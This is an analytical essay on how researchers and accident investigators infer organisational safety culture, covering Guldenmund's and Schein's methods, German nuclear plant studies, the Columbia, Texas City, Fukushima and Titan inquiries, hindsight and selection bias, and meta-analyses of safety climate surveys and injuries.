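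Guldenmund left the list of assumptions out of his journal article on the case because he was uneasy about making such definite claims. He added it later, in an afterword written at his desk. He calls the assumptions preliminary and says he had not fully tested them. The case therefore shows how a researcher proposes assumptions much better than it shows how one checks them. It also doesn't connect them to accidents, because the company's records showed no death or severe injury in almost 70 years, which he concedes may have been mostly luck.

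### The IAEA's guidance for operators

Guldenmund was an outside expert, but the IAEA's *Safety culture in nuclear installations* (2002) recommends a similar procedure for operators to use on themselves. They identify artefacts and espoused values, compare the two, and then elicit the basic assumptions. The guidance suggests looking at artefacts such as office layout, reserved parking spaces and separate dining rooms for executives, which can indicate how much rank matters to people. It also gives advice on designing a questionnaire.

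In its guidance, the IAEA hoped that a better understanding of culture would help operators notice a decline early enough to correct it. But it also wrote that people begin to perceive their own culture only when they meet another one, which makes self-assessment difficult. According to Guldenmund, Schein addresses this by having insiders analyse their culture under an outsider's supervision.

The agency has also offered outside reviews. Guldenmund describes one in which an international team spends a week or two at an installation and judges it on five characteristics, such as whether everyone clearly recognises safety as a value and whether accountability for safety is clear. The team compares the plant with an ideal, which is easier to do consistently than deciphering, but it might never discover a belief that its manual doesn't mention.

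### Two German nuclear plants

Schöbel, Klostermann and colleagues (2017), in *Digging deeper!*, describe a method meant to uncover basic assumptions and still be practical for people in the industry. They developed it at one German nuclear power plant and then tried it at a second.

The researchers listed 64 safety-related work practices, using the literature, interviews and a month of observation. At the first plant, 24 middle managers rated how fully staff carried out each practice. The researchers kept the 54 practices that had high enough ratings and enough agreement among the managers.

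All staff then received a questionnaire about these practices, and 38% completed it. Respondents rated each practice twice on a seven-point scale, for how far the plant followed it and for how far it ideally should. The researchers counted a gap when someone's ideal rating was at least two points higher than their actual one. The eight practices on which at least 40% of respondents had a gap went forward to the next step.

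In the last step, the researchers held hour-long interviews with 15 employees and two day-long workshops with 13 participants in total. Employees drew diagrams of what kept each gap open and what people did to compensate for it. Workshop participants then suggested 21 assumptions behind the parts of the diagrams and voted on which were dominant, leaving six.

The published example is about the practice "Employees are not blamed for reporting errors", on which 41% of respondents saw a gap. The plant's reporting system promised anonymity and no punishment. But senior managers met every morning to discuss the previous day's problems, and when they found an error that nobody had reported, they blamed individuals or departments. Managers saw the meeting and the reporting system as separate, so they underestimated how much blame at the meeting discouraged people from using the system. The assumptions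 participants came up with included "Word goes around who made the error" and "Don't be a jackass". They proposed discussing lessons from the reporting system at the morning meeting, whereas earlier efforts had mostly tried to change how staff saw the system.

At the second plant, 17 middle managers rated the practices and added 11 of their own. The questionnaire response rate was 44% of staff. Respondents saw fewer gaps there, so the researchers lowered the threshold from 40% to 35%, and three practices passed. After 12 interviews and a workshop with seven people, they identified five dominant assumptions.

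All three gaps at the second plant had also appeared at the first, but employees explained them differently. One concerned planning for the loss of expertise when experienced people leave. At one plant, newcomers got extra tasks when they should have been learning their predecessors' jobs, and participants traced this to the assumption "We help each other". The other plant had trouble hiring outside experts, and the assumption there was that expertise "cannot be easily transferred and has to be bought". Schöbel and colleagues conclude that a manager with only the questionnaire results might apply the same remedy to two different problems.

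That is a good argument for doing more than a survey, but the evidence that participants had found the right assumptions is much weaker. "Actual" ratings are people's perceptions, so the gaps were mostly between two things people said, rather than between what they said and what an observer saw them do. The researchers noticed that middle managers found it hard to separate what the plant did from what they wished it did.

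The researchers judged the method's validity by asking participants to rate it, and reported that its validity was adequate. Participants gave average ratings of 4.77 and 4.83 out of 7 for whether the diagrams described the plant's safety culture. The researchers compared these with a neutral midpoint of 3.5, but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4. Neither result meets the study's own threshold for statistical significance if the published averages and spreads are tested against 4. Participants gave higher ratings, averaging 6.08 and 6.50, to what the results implied for change. All these ratings came from people who had helped to produce the results, and the researchers did not compare the assumptions with later events or with an independent assessment.

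### One behaviour, several assumptions

The same behaviour can fit several explanations, and some don't involve culture. Guldenmund gives the example of supervisors who see workers break rules and say nothing. The company may have put the wrong people in the job, or the supervisors and workers may share a belief that the rules don't matter.

A researcher could test several explanations for the service company's reluctance to turn down work. The assumption about customers that Guldenmund proposed would explain it. So would a shortage of money, but that seems less likely because demand for inspections exceeded supply and competition was weak. Pressure from investors is more plausible, since the company had changed hands several times in eight years and its owners wanted to resell it at a profit. If investors were responsible, veterans should remember refusing more jobs before the takeovers.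 Workers may also have given in simply because they had no clear policy to point to when a client objected. In that case, refusals should increase soon after management issues the policy Guldenmund recommended. If he is right about the assumption, many workers would probably keep giving in to clients for some time despite the new policy.

Guldenmund warns that without such predictions, a researcher can easily reason in a circle, because she infers assumptions from behaviour and then has to check them against behaviour.

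Using several methods helps too, since a focus group is unlikely to have the same weaknesses as a site visit. But methods that depend on the same people aren't fully independent. At the service company, Guldenmund recruited focus group participants and interviewees from the 37 people who had volunteered on their questionnaires. If the volunteers were unusually frustrated or unusually loyal, that could have biased all three sources in the same direction.

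He also thinks disagreement between methods can be as informative as agreement. This is true while a researcher is still forming ideas, and the managers' and workers' ratings are a good example. It is less true once she is testing an idea.

### Would a second assessor agree?

According to Guldenmund, Schein treats the assumptions he derives as quite definite. Guldenmund leaves open whether a second researcher would derive the same ones. If the findings depended mainly on whom a company had hired, the company would have little reason to act on them.

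He recommends that assessors work in teams and record how they reached each conclusion, so that others can follow the reasoning. Meijer, for example, regularly compared notes with a student who observed alongside him. This is sensible, but colleagues who talk throughout a project will influence each other, so their agreement at the end is not good evidence of reliability.

A better test would be to have two teams study the same plant without contact and then ask a third party to match their lists. Neither of the studies described here did this. Guldenmund worked alone at the service company. Employees at the two German plants explained the same gap differently, which may reflect a real difference between the plants. But another group of employees from the same plant might also have drawn a different diagram, and the researchers report no such comparison.

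The third party in such a test would have to be strict about what counts as a match. Guldenmund found that when he tried to combine many points of view, the result became so general that it bordered on the trivial. Two teams could both write "people here value independence" and still disagree about whether anyone would stop an unsafe job. Comparing what the teams expect people to do would be more useful for predicting accidents. If they word the assumptions differently but name the same crews and dangerous situations, the wording may not matter much.

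Subcultures make agreement even harder. Some assumptions that came up in the German workshops were held only by a particular group, such as the shift staff who operate the plant. These dropped out when people from all departments voted on which assumptions were dominant. Two careful teams could therefore produce different lists if one spent more time with the operators.

### When members recognise themselves

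Assessors often check their findings with the people they studied. At the service company, Guldenmund noticed that people tended to agree with his observations, and reminded himself that the company had hired him as an expert. People also tend to accept flattering or very general descriptions of themselves. And if people don't notice their own assumptions, it is odd to rely on them to confirm whether they hold them.

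But people can sometimes recognise something they couldn't have stated, as native speakers recognise a rule of grammar when someone explains it. The German workshops may have worked this way, as the diagrams gave employees a way to describe patterns they had previously found hard to express. Even so, a company's denial would also prove little, since it could be defensive.

An assessor could make members' reactions more informative by giving them a choice. Suppose she shows 20 workers five lists of assumptions, one describing their own workplace and four describing similar companies. If they were guessing, about four would pick the right list. If 15 did, the list would describe something distinctive about their workplace, but it might still consist of familiar slogans rather than the beliefs that guide their work.

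Assessors can check an assumption in a new situation without relying on anyone's opinion of it. Schein thinks the best way to understand an organisation is to try to change it, and the error-reporting case would have been a good opportunity to do so. If blame at the morning meeting kept people quiet, reports should have increased once managers began to discuss lessons from the reporting system there. Schöbel and colleagues never found out, because neither plant went ahead with the planned changes. Willingness to carry them out collapsed after the German government decided in June 2011, following the Fukushima disaster, to close its oldest nuclear plants at once and the rest within 11 years.

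## What have investigators concluded about culture after accidents?

Assessors who visit a working plant rarely learn whether the beliefs they infer would ever have caused an accident. Accident investigators already know what went wrong, and they can question witnesses and read internal documents to work backwards to what people in the organisation took for granted. Their inquiries are the main reason many people think culture causes disasters. Three of the best known concern a space shuttle, an oil refinery and a nuclear power station.

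### Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people on board. Insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank after lift-off and damaged the heat protection on the left wing. According to *Why The Accident Occurred*, the second part of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report, NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam".

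Debris had been hitting shuttles for years before the Columbia accident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found a "pattern of acceptance" throughout NASA, in which people tolerated foam problems without enough engineering justification. Safety staff were supposed to challenge this but didn't speak up.

NASA had done something similar before it lost the shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Hot gas leaked past a rubber seal in a joint of one of Challenger's booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight. The joint had behaved unexpectedly on earlier flights, but neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, tested it well enough to find out why. Their managers came to see the problem as an acceptable risk, although it violated a design requirement. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the Challenger commission also faulted NASA for making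 a contractor show that a launch would be dangerous, instead of asking for evidence that it would be safe. NASA's managers would have asked for proof of danger only if they already presumed that the launch was safe.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, her 1996 study of the accident. People gradually come to treat a departure from their own standards as normal because they keep accepting it and nothing terrible happens. In Vaughan's account, the engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's procedures and did not knowingly gamble with astronauts' lives. After each flight they judged that the damage was tolerable, then used that judgement as the starting point for the next flight. This resembles Schein's account of how a proposal that seems to work becomes an assumption. The operators of the invented chemical plant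 also normalise deviance when they keep a vibrating pump running because it has never caught fire.

NASA at first spoke more cautiously about the shuttle. When flights resumed in 1988, its head of space flight, Richard Truly, said the agency would always have to treat the shuttle "like an R&D test program". In September 2001 another senior official, William Readdy, testified that NASA had cut the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five.

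The flight record could not have confirmed Readdy's figure. The shuttle flew 87 missions between the two accidents without losing a crew. If each flight had a 1-in-100 chance of disaster, the chance of such a run was 42% (0.99⁸⁷). If the risk was five times lower, the chance was 84%. The run was therefore only twice as likely at the lower risk, which is weak evidence for such a confident claim.

NASA's planning also conflicted with Truly's words. Managers scheduled launches as if the shuttle could be ready on or near any date they set, and construction of the International Space Station came to depend on those dates. The board inferred that NASA still assumed the shuttle could fly regularly and predictably, even after technical problems had grounded the fleet for a month or more on three occasions. This inference seems sound, since schedules are a good record of what planners expect. The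 board also traced NASA's failure to see its own faults to the Apollo moon landings, which had left staff with an image of the agency as a "perfect place". This claim is much harder to check because it attributes behaviour in 2003 to a feeling that dates from 1969.

Other explanations fit the same facts. The shuttle programme had lost 40% of its purchasing power over a decade. NASA had cut the shuttle workforce and outsourced responsibilities, including safety oversight. Warwick reported at the time that the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, described the organisational cause as "the loss within NASA of its system of checks and balances". Safety staff who had lost their independence might have kept quiet about the foam whatever they believed.

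The board thought NASA's culture had resisted the reforms that followed Challenger, and cited the return of old problems such as schedule pressure and a silent safety programme. But NASA had carried out only part of those reforms. The Challenger commission had asked for a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA set up the office without that authority, and each space flight centre kept a safety organisation that reported to the centre's own director. A reform that leaves the old reporting lines in place might well fail in any culture.

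The Columbia Accident Investigation Board didn't try to separate these explanations, and didn't need to, because it counted an organisation's practices as part of its culture, along with values, norms and beliefs. Elsewhere in the report, it wrote that management practices were "as much a cause of the accident as the foam", which is almost the same wording it used about culture. This broad definition suited a board that wanted NASA to fix everything, but it makes the finding less useful for testing the layered model, because the finding would stand even if the innermost layer had played no part.

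### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion and fire at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency, investigated the accident and found deficiencies at all levels of BP. At the board's urging, BP formed and funded an independent panel, led by former US secretary of state James Baker, to review safety culture, management systems and corporate oversight at all five of its US refineries.

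The Baker panel focused on process safety, the prevention of explosions, fires and toxic leaks. At all five refineries, it found that work was poorly disciplined, that people put up with "serious deviations from safe operating practices", and that they seemed complacent about the gravest dangers, according to Convenience Store News' *Panel Finds Dangerous Conditions at BP's U.S. Refineries*.

BP said that it valued safety. It emphasised personal safety and significantly improved its injury record, but it had not adequately established process safety as a core value, according to a passage quoted in EHS Today's *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership* (2007). The journalist Uchenna Izundu quoted the panel's conclusion that BP believed its process safety was acceptable because it had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign of this.

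Assessors usually look for assumptions by comparing what people say with what they do. An assessor who did only that at BP might have found nothing wrong, because managers said they cared about injuries, and injuries fell. The danger lay in a subject that the company didn't discuss enough, and an assessor would have had to know about it beforehand to notice how little it was discussed.

It is also doubtful whether the belief belonged to the core, because "Our injury rate is falling, so our refineries are under control" is reasoning that a manager could put on a slide and a process engineer could object to. If nobody objected, everyone may have taken it for granted, or nobody in the room may have known enough to object.

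A simpler explanation is that managers watched injury rates because they received them regularly and had no comparable figure for the risk of an explosion. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board proposed remedies that would suit such a company, asking BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety, improve its incident reporting, and use new indicators of safety performance. How managers responded to poor results on the new indicators would help show which explanation is right. Managers who had only lacked information should act on the results, while those who believed that few injuries meant few dangers would be more likely to question them.

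The Baker panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) described in its opening statement how such beliefs might grow. As time passes without an explosion, workers come to rely on how they did things before, and they accept hazards and deviations from procedure. The panel wrote, "People can forget to be afraid." It did not use Vaughan's term there, but it described the same process. It offered this as a general account of how safety decays, not as the history of one decision at Texas City.

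### Fukushima Daiichi

After the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan released radioactive material, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. The plant belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

Investigators mostly cited artefacts and behaviour that were signs of poor preparation and communication. A Japanese government committee found in July 2012 that TEPCO's workforce was "vertically-segmented" and that nobody dealing with the accident based the necessary tasks on an overview of the whole situation. The International House of Japan (2026) reviewed the earlier inquiries and reports that many of them criticised TEPCO's employees for obeying superiors without question.

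The industry's belief and its public message were much the same. According to the International House of Japan, an independent Japanese investigation blamed "the trap of the absolute safety myth". People tell one another myths, so this one was at least partly an espoused belief. It might still have become a basic assumption if people in the industry heard it so often that they stopped asking whether it was true.

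The IAEA, which published its own report in 2015, thought this had happened. Its director general, Yukiya Amano, wrote that a major factor in the accident was a widespread assumption in Japan that its plants were so safe that an accident of this magnitude was "simply unthinkable". The operators accepted the assumption, and neither the regulators nor the government challenged it, according to NucNet's *Japan Thought Major Nuclear Accident Was Simply Unthinkable, Says IAEA Fukushima Report*. In slides about the report, the IAEA (2016) called this a "basic assumption" that everyone involved shared and reinforced in one another. No other inquiry comes as close to Schein's model. The agency concluded that people and organisations should continually question their basic assumptions.

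Three years earlier, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament (NAIIC) had a different emphasis. Its chairman called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people could and should have foreseen and prevented.

The IAEA's "unthinkable" and the commission's "should have been foreseen" can be compatible if the IAEA was describing what people thought and the commission was judging what they should have concluded from the evidence. But the two descriptions suggest different failures. If nobody at TEPCO seriously considered a tsunami of that size, the layered model describes the problem well. If some people did consider it and others set their worries aside because precautions were expensive, the accident was not unthinkable.

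The silence could also come from power rather than shared belief. One of the inquiries quoted by the International House of Japan described a company that had a large influence on its regulators and then passed accountability to them. Such regulators might leave an assumption unchallenged without holding it themselves. An engineer who doubts that the plant is safe but obeys his superiors doesn't share the assumption either, though to an outsider he behaves like someone who does.

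### Titan

The loss of the submersible Titan shows how hard it can be to separate belief from power. Titan, built and operated by the American company OceanGate, imploded on 18 June 2023 while descending to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) lists the company's inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection as the main causes, and a "toxic workplace culture" among the other factors.

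OceanGate's behaviour fell far short of its stated values. According to the Coast Guard's section on culture, which Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan* reproduces, the company had a 155-page health and safety manual that encouraged staff to raise concerns, but only four of its pages were about safety on dives. The chief executive, Stockton Rush, fired his director of operations shortly after a 2018 meeting about the director's critical inspection of the first hull. Rush also chose to secure the Titan's front dome with four bolts instead of 18 because it took less time. The bolts sheared as the crew hoisted the submersible aboard its support ship, and the dome fell off. But it is hard to find an unstated belief in any of this. Rush told an interviewer that he had broken rules to build the Titan, and several of his employees plainly disagreed with him. Those who stayed and kept quiet may have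 trusted the hull or wanted to keep their jobs.

Canadian investigators looked more closely at beliefs. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* (2026) defines safety culture partly in terms of shared basic assumptions. The board concluded that OceanGate's staff made assumptions about the hull's properties and the adequacy of its testing, and tended to disregard information that contradicted them. In July 2022, for instance, people inside the Titan heard a loud bang as it surfaced. Four days later a strain gauge on the hull gave abnormal readings that may have been a sign of damage, but OceanGate kept the hull in service. The board also blamed Rush's power, pressure to agree, and the lack of outside oversight. By 2023 the company had too few experts left in engineering and marine operations, and that shortage could explain why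 it missed a warning in its own data, even if its staff shared no assumptions about the hull.

### Investigators know how the story ends

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an event was easier to foresee than it was, once one knows that it happened. It is a particular problem for anyone who infers beliefs from artefacts. Every large organisation has overdue repairs, e-mails raising concerns and procedures that people skip. Most of these lead to nothing, and before an accident it is hard to tell which ones matter. Afterwards, an investigator can pick out the dozen that concern foam or seals and put them in order, which makes the pattern seem obvious. The investigator may then conclude that people shared an assumption that foam was harmless, when they may partly have lacked the time to deal with it in a programme with many other problems.

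Some investigators try to guard against this. *Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (Flory, 2015) reports that the IAEA's work on Fukushima used the safety standards in force at the time of the accident as its benchmark. This sensible rule stops investigators from blaming people for breaking standards that came later, as the first Soviet account of Chernobyl did when it blamed operators for breaking rules that had not existed. But investigators still know which standards turned out to matter.

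Investigators' expectations also matter. According to a passage of its report published by Spaceflight Now, the Columbia board thought from the outset that the accident was probably rooted to some degree in NASA's history and culture. It broadened its mandate to study them, and grew more convinced as it worked. The Baker panel's terms of reference included culture from the start. A group that sets out to examine an organisation's culture after a disaster is very unlikely to report that the culture was fine, though this doesn't make either group's conclusions wrong.

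### Looking only at organisations that failed

The more serious problem for prediction is selection on the outcome, which means choosing cases because they had the result being explained. Investigators examine organisations that have had accidents and seldom give the same attention to similar organisations that have had none.

Imagine 100 chemical plants, four of which have a major accident within ten years. Investigators visit those four and find that staff at every one of them tolerated deviations from safe procedure. Nobody investigates the other 96. If somebody did, the results might look like this:

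| | Major accident | No major accident |
|---|---|---|
| Staff tolerate deviations | 4 | 76 |
| Staff do not tolerate deviations | 0 | 20 |

All four failed plants have the trait, but so do 76 of the 96 others. Because the trait is so common, there would be about a 40% chance that all four accidents would happen at plants that had it, even if it had nothing to do with accidents. A regulator who used it as a warning sign would have to flag 80 plants to identify the four that failed.

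Now suppose that only ten of the 96 accident-free plants tolerated deviations. Four of the 14 plants with the trait would then have had an accident, compared with none of the 86 without it. That would happen by chance only about once in 4,000 times, so the regulator would have an excellent warning sign. Yet the investigators' four reports would be identical in both cases, because they cover only the plants that had accidents. To tell a useful warning sign from a common habit, the regulator also needs some idea of how many accident-free plants tolerated deviations.

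BP's refineries come close to being a real example. Unusually, the Baker panel also studied refineries that had not just had an explosion, and it found the same tolerance of deviations and complacency at all five sites. So nobody could have used these traits to predict that the disaster would happen at Texas City rather than at one of the others. The traits may still have raised the risk at all five, with chance determining where the disaster happened. Testing this would require comparing BP with other oil companies. The panel wrote that it was "under no illusion" that such deficiencies were limited to BP. If the panel was right, many refineries belong in the top right-hand cell.

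The Fukushima finding has the same weakness on a larger scale. If the whole Japanese nuclear industry assumed that its plants were safe, then so did people at the plants that never had such an accident. The assumption might help explain why the country was badly prepared, but it can't explain why the disaster happened at Fukushima Daiichi rather than at another plant. Explaining that requires facts about the site and the tsunami.

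The Transportation Safety Board of Canada partly acknowledged the difficulty in the case of the Titan, noting that power in small companies often lies with one person at the top and that this doesn't automatically harm safety. There must be thousands of companies with a domineering founder and no fatal accidents. But the board could not identify any other crewed deep-ocean submersible with carbon fibre in its pressure hull. Anyone trying to guess in 2022 which submersible would fail could have picked out the Titan by its hull material, without assessing the company's culture.

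Comparing failures with successes helps only up to a point. The Columbia board listed the characteristics of institutions that put reliability ahead of cost and schedule, measured the shuttle programme against them, and found that it fell short. However, the board already knew which organisation had lost a spacecraft. An investigator with that knowledge may see an engineer's departure from procedure as tolerated deviance in an organisation that had an accident and as good judgement in one that didn't. A more convincing method would be to remove every mention of accidents from the files of, say, ten similar organisations and ask people who don't know the results to rate each culture. Another option is to use assessments written before an accident, which avoid hindsight altogether.

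### Can an inquiry be right without predicting anything?

Investigators could fairly reply that most of this is irrelevant to their work, which was to explain one accident and prevent the next, not to forecast accidents. A cause can be worth removing even if it is common. Oxygen is present in every building, so it can't help predict which one will catch fire, but removing it puts a fire out. Similarly, if nearly all refineries tolerate dangerous deviations, nearly all of them have a reason to stop.

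This reply is right up to a point. It implies that an inquiry should be judged on whether it has shown a cause, which investigators can do without a comparison group if they trace each step. OceanGate's crew heard a bang, the company didn't inspect the hull thoroughly, a gauge gave odd readings, and the company had no defined plan for dealing with anomalies. Retiring the hull at that point would almost certainly have saved five lives, and investigators can conclude this without data on other submersibles.

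However, every step in that chain is something people did or failed to do. To trace it back to a belief, an investigator would have to show that people with a different belief would have acted differently under the same boss, with the same budget and the same absent regulator. The Coast Guard's report doesn't show this. It concludes that the disaster would probably not have happened if OceanGate had followed its own manual and fostered "transparency and accountability", but that scenario changes several things at once, mostly conduct and management. At Columbia and Texas City, too, investigators made a much stronger case that people had accepted deviations than that a particular unstated belief had led them to do so.

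Their recommendations have the same emphasis. The Challenger commission wanted a new joint and an independent safety office, the Chemical Safety Board wanted better indicators, and the Coast Guard wanted more oversight of submersibles. These are changes to artefacts and structures, which an outsider can inspect. The IAEA's advice to keep questioning basic assumptions addresses the core, but it would be hard to tell whether a company was following it.

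Even the more concrete corrections are hard to evaluate when disasters are rare. NASA made many of the changes investigators asked for after Challenger, and for more than 14 years no crew died on a shuttle. Anyone checking in 2002 could reasonably have concluded that the reforms had worked. After Columbia, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the causes of the institutional failure behind Challenger "have not been fixed".

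## Do safety climate surveys predict injuries?

Workplaces with worse safety climate scores generally have more injuries afterwards, but the link is modest, and some of it probably reflects the effect of injuries on scores. Everyday injuries are common enough that researchers can survey workers at many workplaces about safety and then count who gets hurt. Disaster inquiries, by contrast, work backwards from an accident, usually at the one organisation that had it.

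### What the questionnaires ask

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the middle layer of the model, because a questionnaire captures only what people can state. Min, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury*, for example, surveyed Korean workers with five statements that Danish researchers had also used:

- management makes sure everyone gets the safety information they need;
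- management encourages people to follow safety rules even when the schedule is tight;
- management involves employees in decisions about safety;
- employees help each other to work safely;
- employees consider minor accidents a normal part of daily work.

Agreeing with the last statement counts as a sign of a poor climate. Operators at the invented chemical plant, who keep vibrating pumps running, could sincerely agree with the other four. The last statement comes closest to a basic assumption because it is about what colleagues take for granted, but someone who shares the belief may not notice that anyone holds it. Among 5,512 Korean workers, Min and colleagues found direct links between injuries and the statements about tight schedules and about helping each other, but no direct link for the last statement. Only 77 of the workers reported an injury in the past year, so the survey could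 easily have missed a real link.

Researchers disagree on how much of the middle layer a climate survey should cover. Guldenmund includes attitudes, but *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) follows Zohar's later definition, which covers only employees' perceptions of their organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices, not their own attitudes to safety.

### The meta-analyses

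A correlation measures how closely two quantities go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. A negative correlation between climate scores and injuries means that better scores go with fewer injuries. A meta-analysis combines the correlations from many studies. Researchers doing meta-analyses in this field usually also "correct" the correlations, which means estimating how strong they would be if the measurements contained no random error.

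Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009) combined 90 published studies in *Workplace Safety*, leaving out driving accidents. They separated individual safety climate scores, which reflect one worker's view of the workplace, from group scores, which describe a whole crew or site. A group score is usually the average of the members' answers, calculated after checking that they agree.

| What the researchers compared | Results combined | Corrected correlation |
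|---|---|---|
| Individual climate scores and safe behaviour | 31 | 0.49 |
| Group climate scores and safe behaviour | 10 | 0.51 |
| Individual climate scores and accidents or injuries | 27 | −0.14 |
| Group climate scores and accidents or injuries | 13 | −0.39 |

For individuals, climate correlates much more strongly with behaviour than with injuries, as we would expect if climate affects injuries mainly by changing what people do. Christian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between safe behaviour and injuries. If climate worked only through behaviour, multiplying this by the 0.49 correlation between climate and behaviour should give the correlation between climate and injuries. The result is about −0.15, almost exactly what they found. This supports the explanation, but the same numbers could also arise if injuries changed people's view of the workplace. Cooper and Phillips (2004),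 in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, warn that the path from climate through behaviour to accidents is less clear-cut than people commonly assume.

Individuals' views of the safety climate were also more weakly correlated with injuries than some of their personality traits were. Conscientiousness and the belief that one controls what happens in one's life each had a correlation of −0.26 with accidents and injuries.

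In many studies of safety climate and injuries, researchers ask workers about the climate today and their injuries over the past year. They may then say that climate predicts injuries, although the injuries came first. Beus and colleagues therefore sorted the studies they analysed by whether the climate measurement or the injuries came first, and left out any where they couldn't tell.

For groups, the corrected correlation was −0.29 when the injuries came first and −0.24 when the survey came first. Beus and colleagues conclude that injuries predict climate better than climate predicts injuries, but they call the difference very small. With only 10 and 11 results to combine, it could easily be chance. Clarke's earlier meta-analysis (2006) found the opposite pattern. According to Beus and colleagues, she found −0.33 in studies that surveyed climate first and −0.22 in those that looked back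 at past injuries, but she mixed individual and group scores. Christian and colleagues give −0.22 as her overall figure. The safest reading is that the link exists in both orders and nobody has shown that one is stronger.

For individual workers, Beus and colleagues found 32 results in which the injuries came before the survey, with a corrected correlation of −0.16 between climate and injuries. They found only one study, of 49 workers, that surveyed individuals first and then recorded their injuries. As late as 2010, researchers had therefore barely tested whether a worker's view of the climate predicts that worker's later injuries.

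The correlation also varies widely between settings. For groups surveyed before the injuries, Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation could lie anywhere from −0.65 to 0.18. In some workplaces, a good score may not predict fewer injuries, and may even be associated with slightly more.

Part of the variation comes from what the questionnaires include. Four specialists rated 29 of them against Zohar's definition, and a common question that didn't fit was how dangerous the job is. Oil rig workers will rate their jobs as dangerous however well their managers behave, and they may also get hurt more often. In studies where the injuries happened before the survey, questionnaires with more of this irrelevant content were more strongly linked to injuries. A safety manager who only wants a forecast might be happy to keep such questions, but they make the survey look like better evidence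 about culture than it is.

Among the questions that did belong, those about management's commitment to safety predicted injuries best. In studies that ran the survey before the injuries were counted, their corrected correlation with injuries was −0.30, and it stayed negative across the estimated range of settings. Questions about safety procedures and safety communication each had a correlation of 0.19, meaning that better scores went with more injuries, but each figure comes from four small studies.

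There is much less evidence about serious injuries. Only two of the 11 group results in which the survey came first were limited to injuries that US employers must record, which generally need more than first aid. Their average uncorrected correlation was −0.08, from a combined sample of 50. Even these injuries are very different from explosions. In *Leading and lagging*, Payne and colleagues (2010) measured a separate "process safety climate" when they studied incidents in chemical processing.

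### What a small correlation means

Researchers often square a correlation to find the share of the variance in injuries that is associated with differences in climate scores. For a correlation of −0.2, that share is 4% (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). The other 96% is associated with other factors, including the type of work, the equipment, the staff and luck.

Suppose a company has many similar sites, and their climate scores correlate at −0.2 with the next year's injuries. If managers pick two sites at random and predict that the one with the worse climate score will have more injuries, they will be right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With the stronger correlation of −0.39 for groups, they would be right about 63% of the time. Both percentages assume that climate scores and injuries follow a bell curve.

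Forecasting injuries at a single site is harder. Say the sites average 20 injuries a year, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread) of 8. Without a survey, a manager who predicted between 4 and 36 injuries at a given site would be right about 95% of the time. If a survey then shows that the site's climate is one standard deviation worse than average, the best forecast rises from 20 to 21.6, and the range becomes 6 to 37. It would be unfair to discipline the site's manager, or to reassure its workers, because of such a small change in the forecast.

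The same survey could still be worth paying for across the whole company. The 40 sites with the worst scores would average about 22 injuries each, or roughly 90 more in total than 40 average sites. If head office can inspect only 40 sites, choosing these would be better than choosing at random, unless it has better information, such as last year's injury log.

Corrected correlations overstate how well a survey used in this way predicts injuries, because a manager has to work with the real questionnaire, including its random error. For groups surveyed first, the correlation was −0.22 before correction and −0.24 after, so −0.2 is a reasonable figure for this example.

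A small correlation can also go with a large difference in risk when the outcome is rare, so the figure of −0.14 for individuals is less weak than it looks. If half of a workforce has a 5% chance of injury each year and the other half has a 10% chance, being in the second half doubles a worker's risk. Yet the correlation between which half workers are in and whether they are injured is just under 0.1, which accounts for less than 1% of the variance, because even in the riskier half nine in ten workers have no injury that year.

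### Three studies up close

In *The predictive validity of safety climate*, Johnson (2007) thought the concept's credibility was suffering because researchers had not firmly established that safety climate surveys predicted anything. He gave a 16-item questionnaire to 292 employees at three sites of a heavy manufacturing company, then collected data on their behaviour and accidents for the next five months. He reports that the survey effectively predicted both, and that he could cut it to 11 items with little loss.

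Johnson measured climate before injuries, which is the right order for testing prediction, but three sites are too few to show whether a site's score predicts its injuries. Three sites can be ranked in six ways, so the climate ranking would match the injury ranking one time in six by chance. Five months is also short, and Beus and colleagues found that among group studies with the survey first, the link between climate and injuries weakened as researchers counted injuries over longer periods.

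*Is perception of safety climate a relevant predictor for occupational accidents?* (2018), a much larger Danish study with a longer follow-up, followed 3,864 blue-collar workers who answered a national survey in both 2012 and 2014. The researchers counted how many of five safety climate problems each worker reported in 2012. In 2014 they asked whether the worker had been in an accident in the past 12 months that led to more than one day of sick leave. Most of the accidents therefore happened more than a year after the first survey.

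In 2012, 28% of the workers reported one problem, 10% reported two and 17% reported three or more. The odds of an accident are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Compared with workers who reported no problems, those with two had 1.84 times the odds of an accident (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.77), and those with three or more had 2.22 times the odds (1.60 to 3.09). The intervals indicate how far chance might have shifted these odds ratios.

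If 5% of the workers with no problems had such an accident during the year, 2.22 would mean that about 10.5% of those with three or more problems had one. That is roughly double the risk, but nearly nine in ten of the workers with the worst scores would still have no such accident that year.

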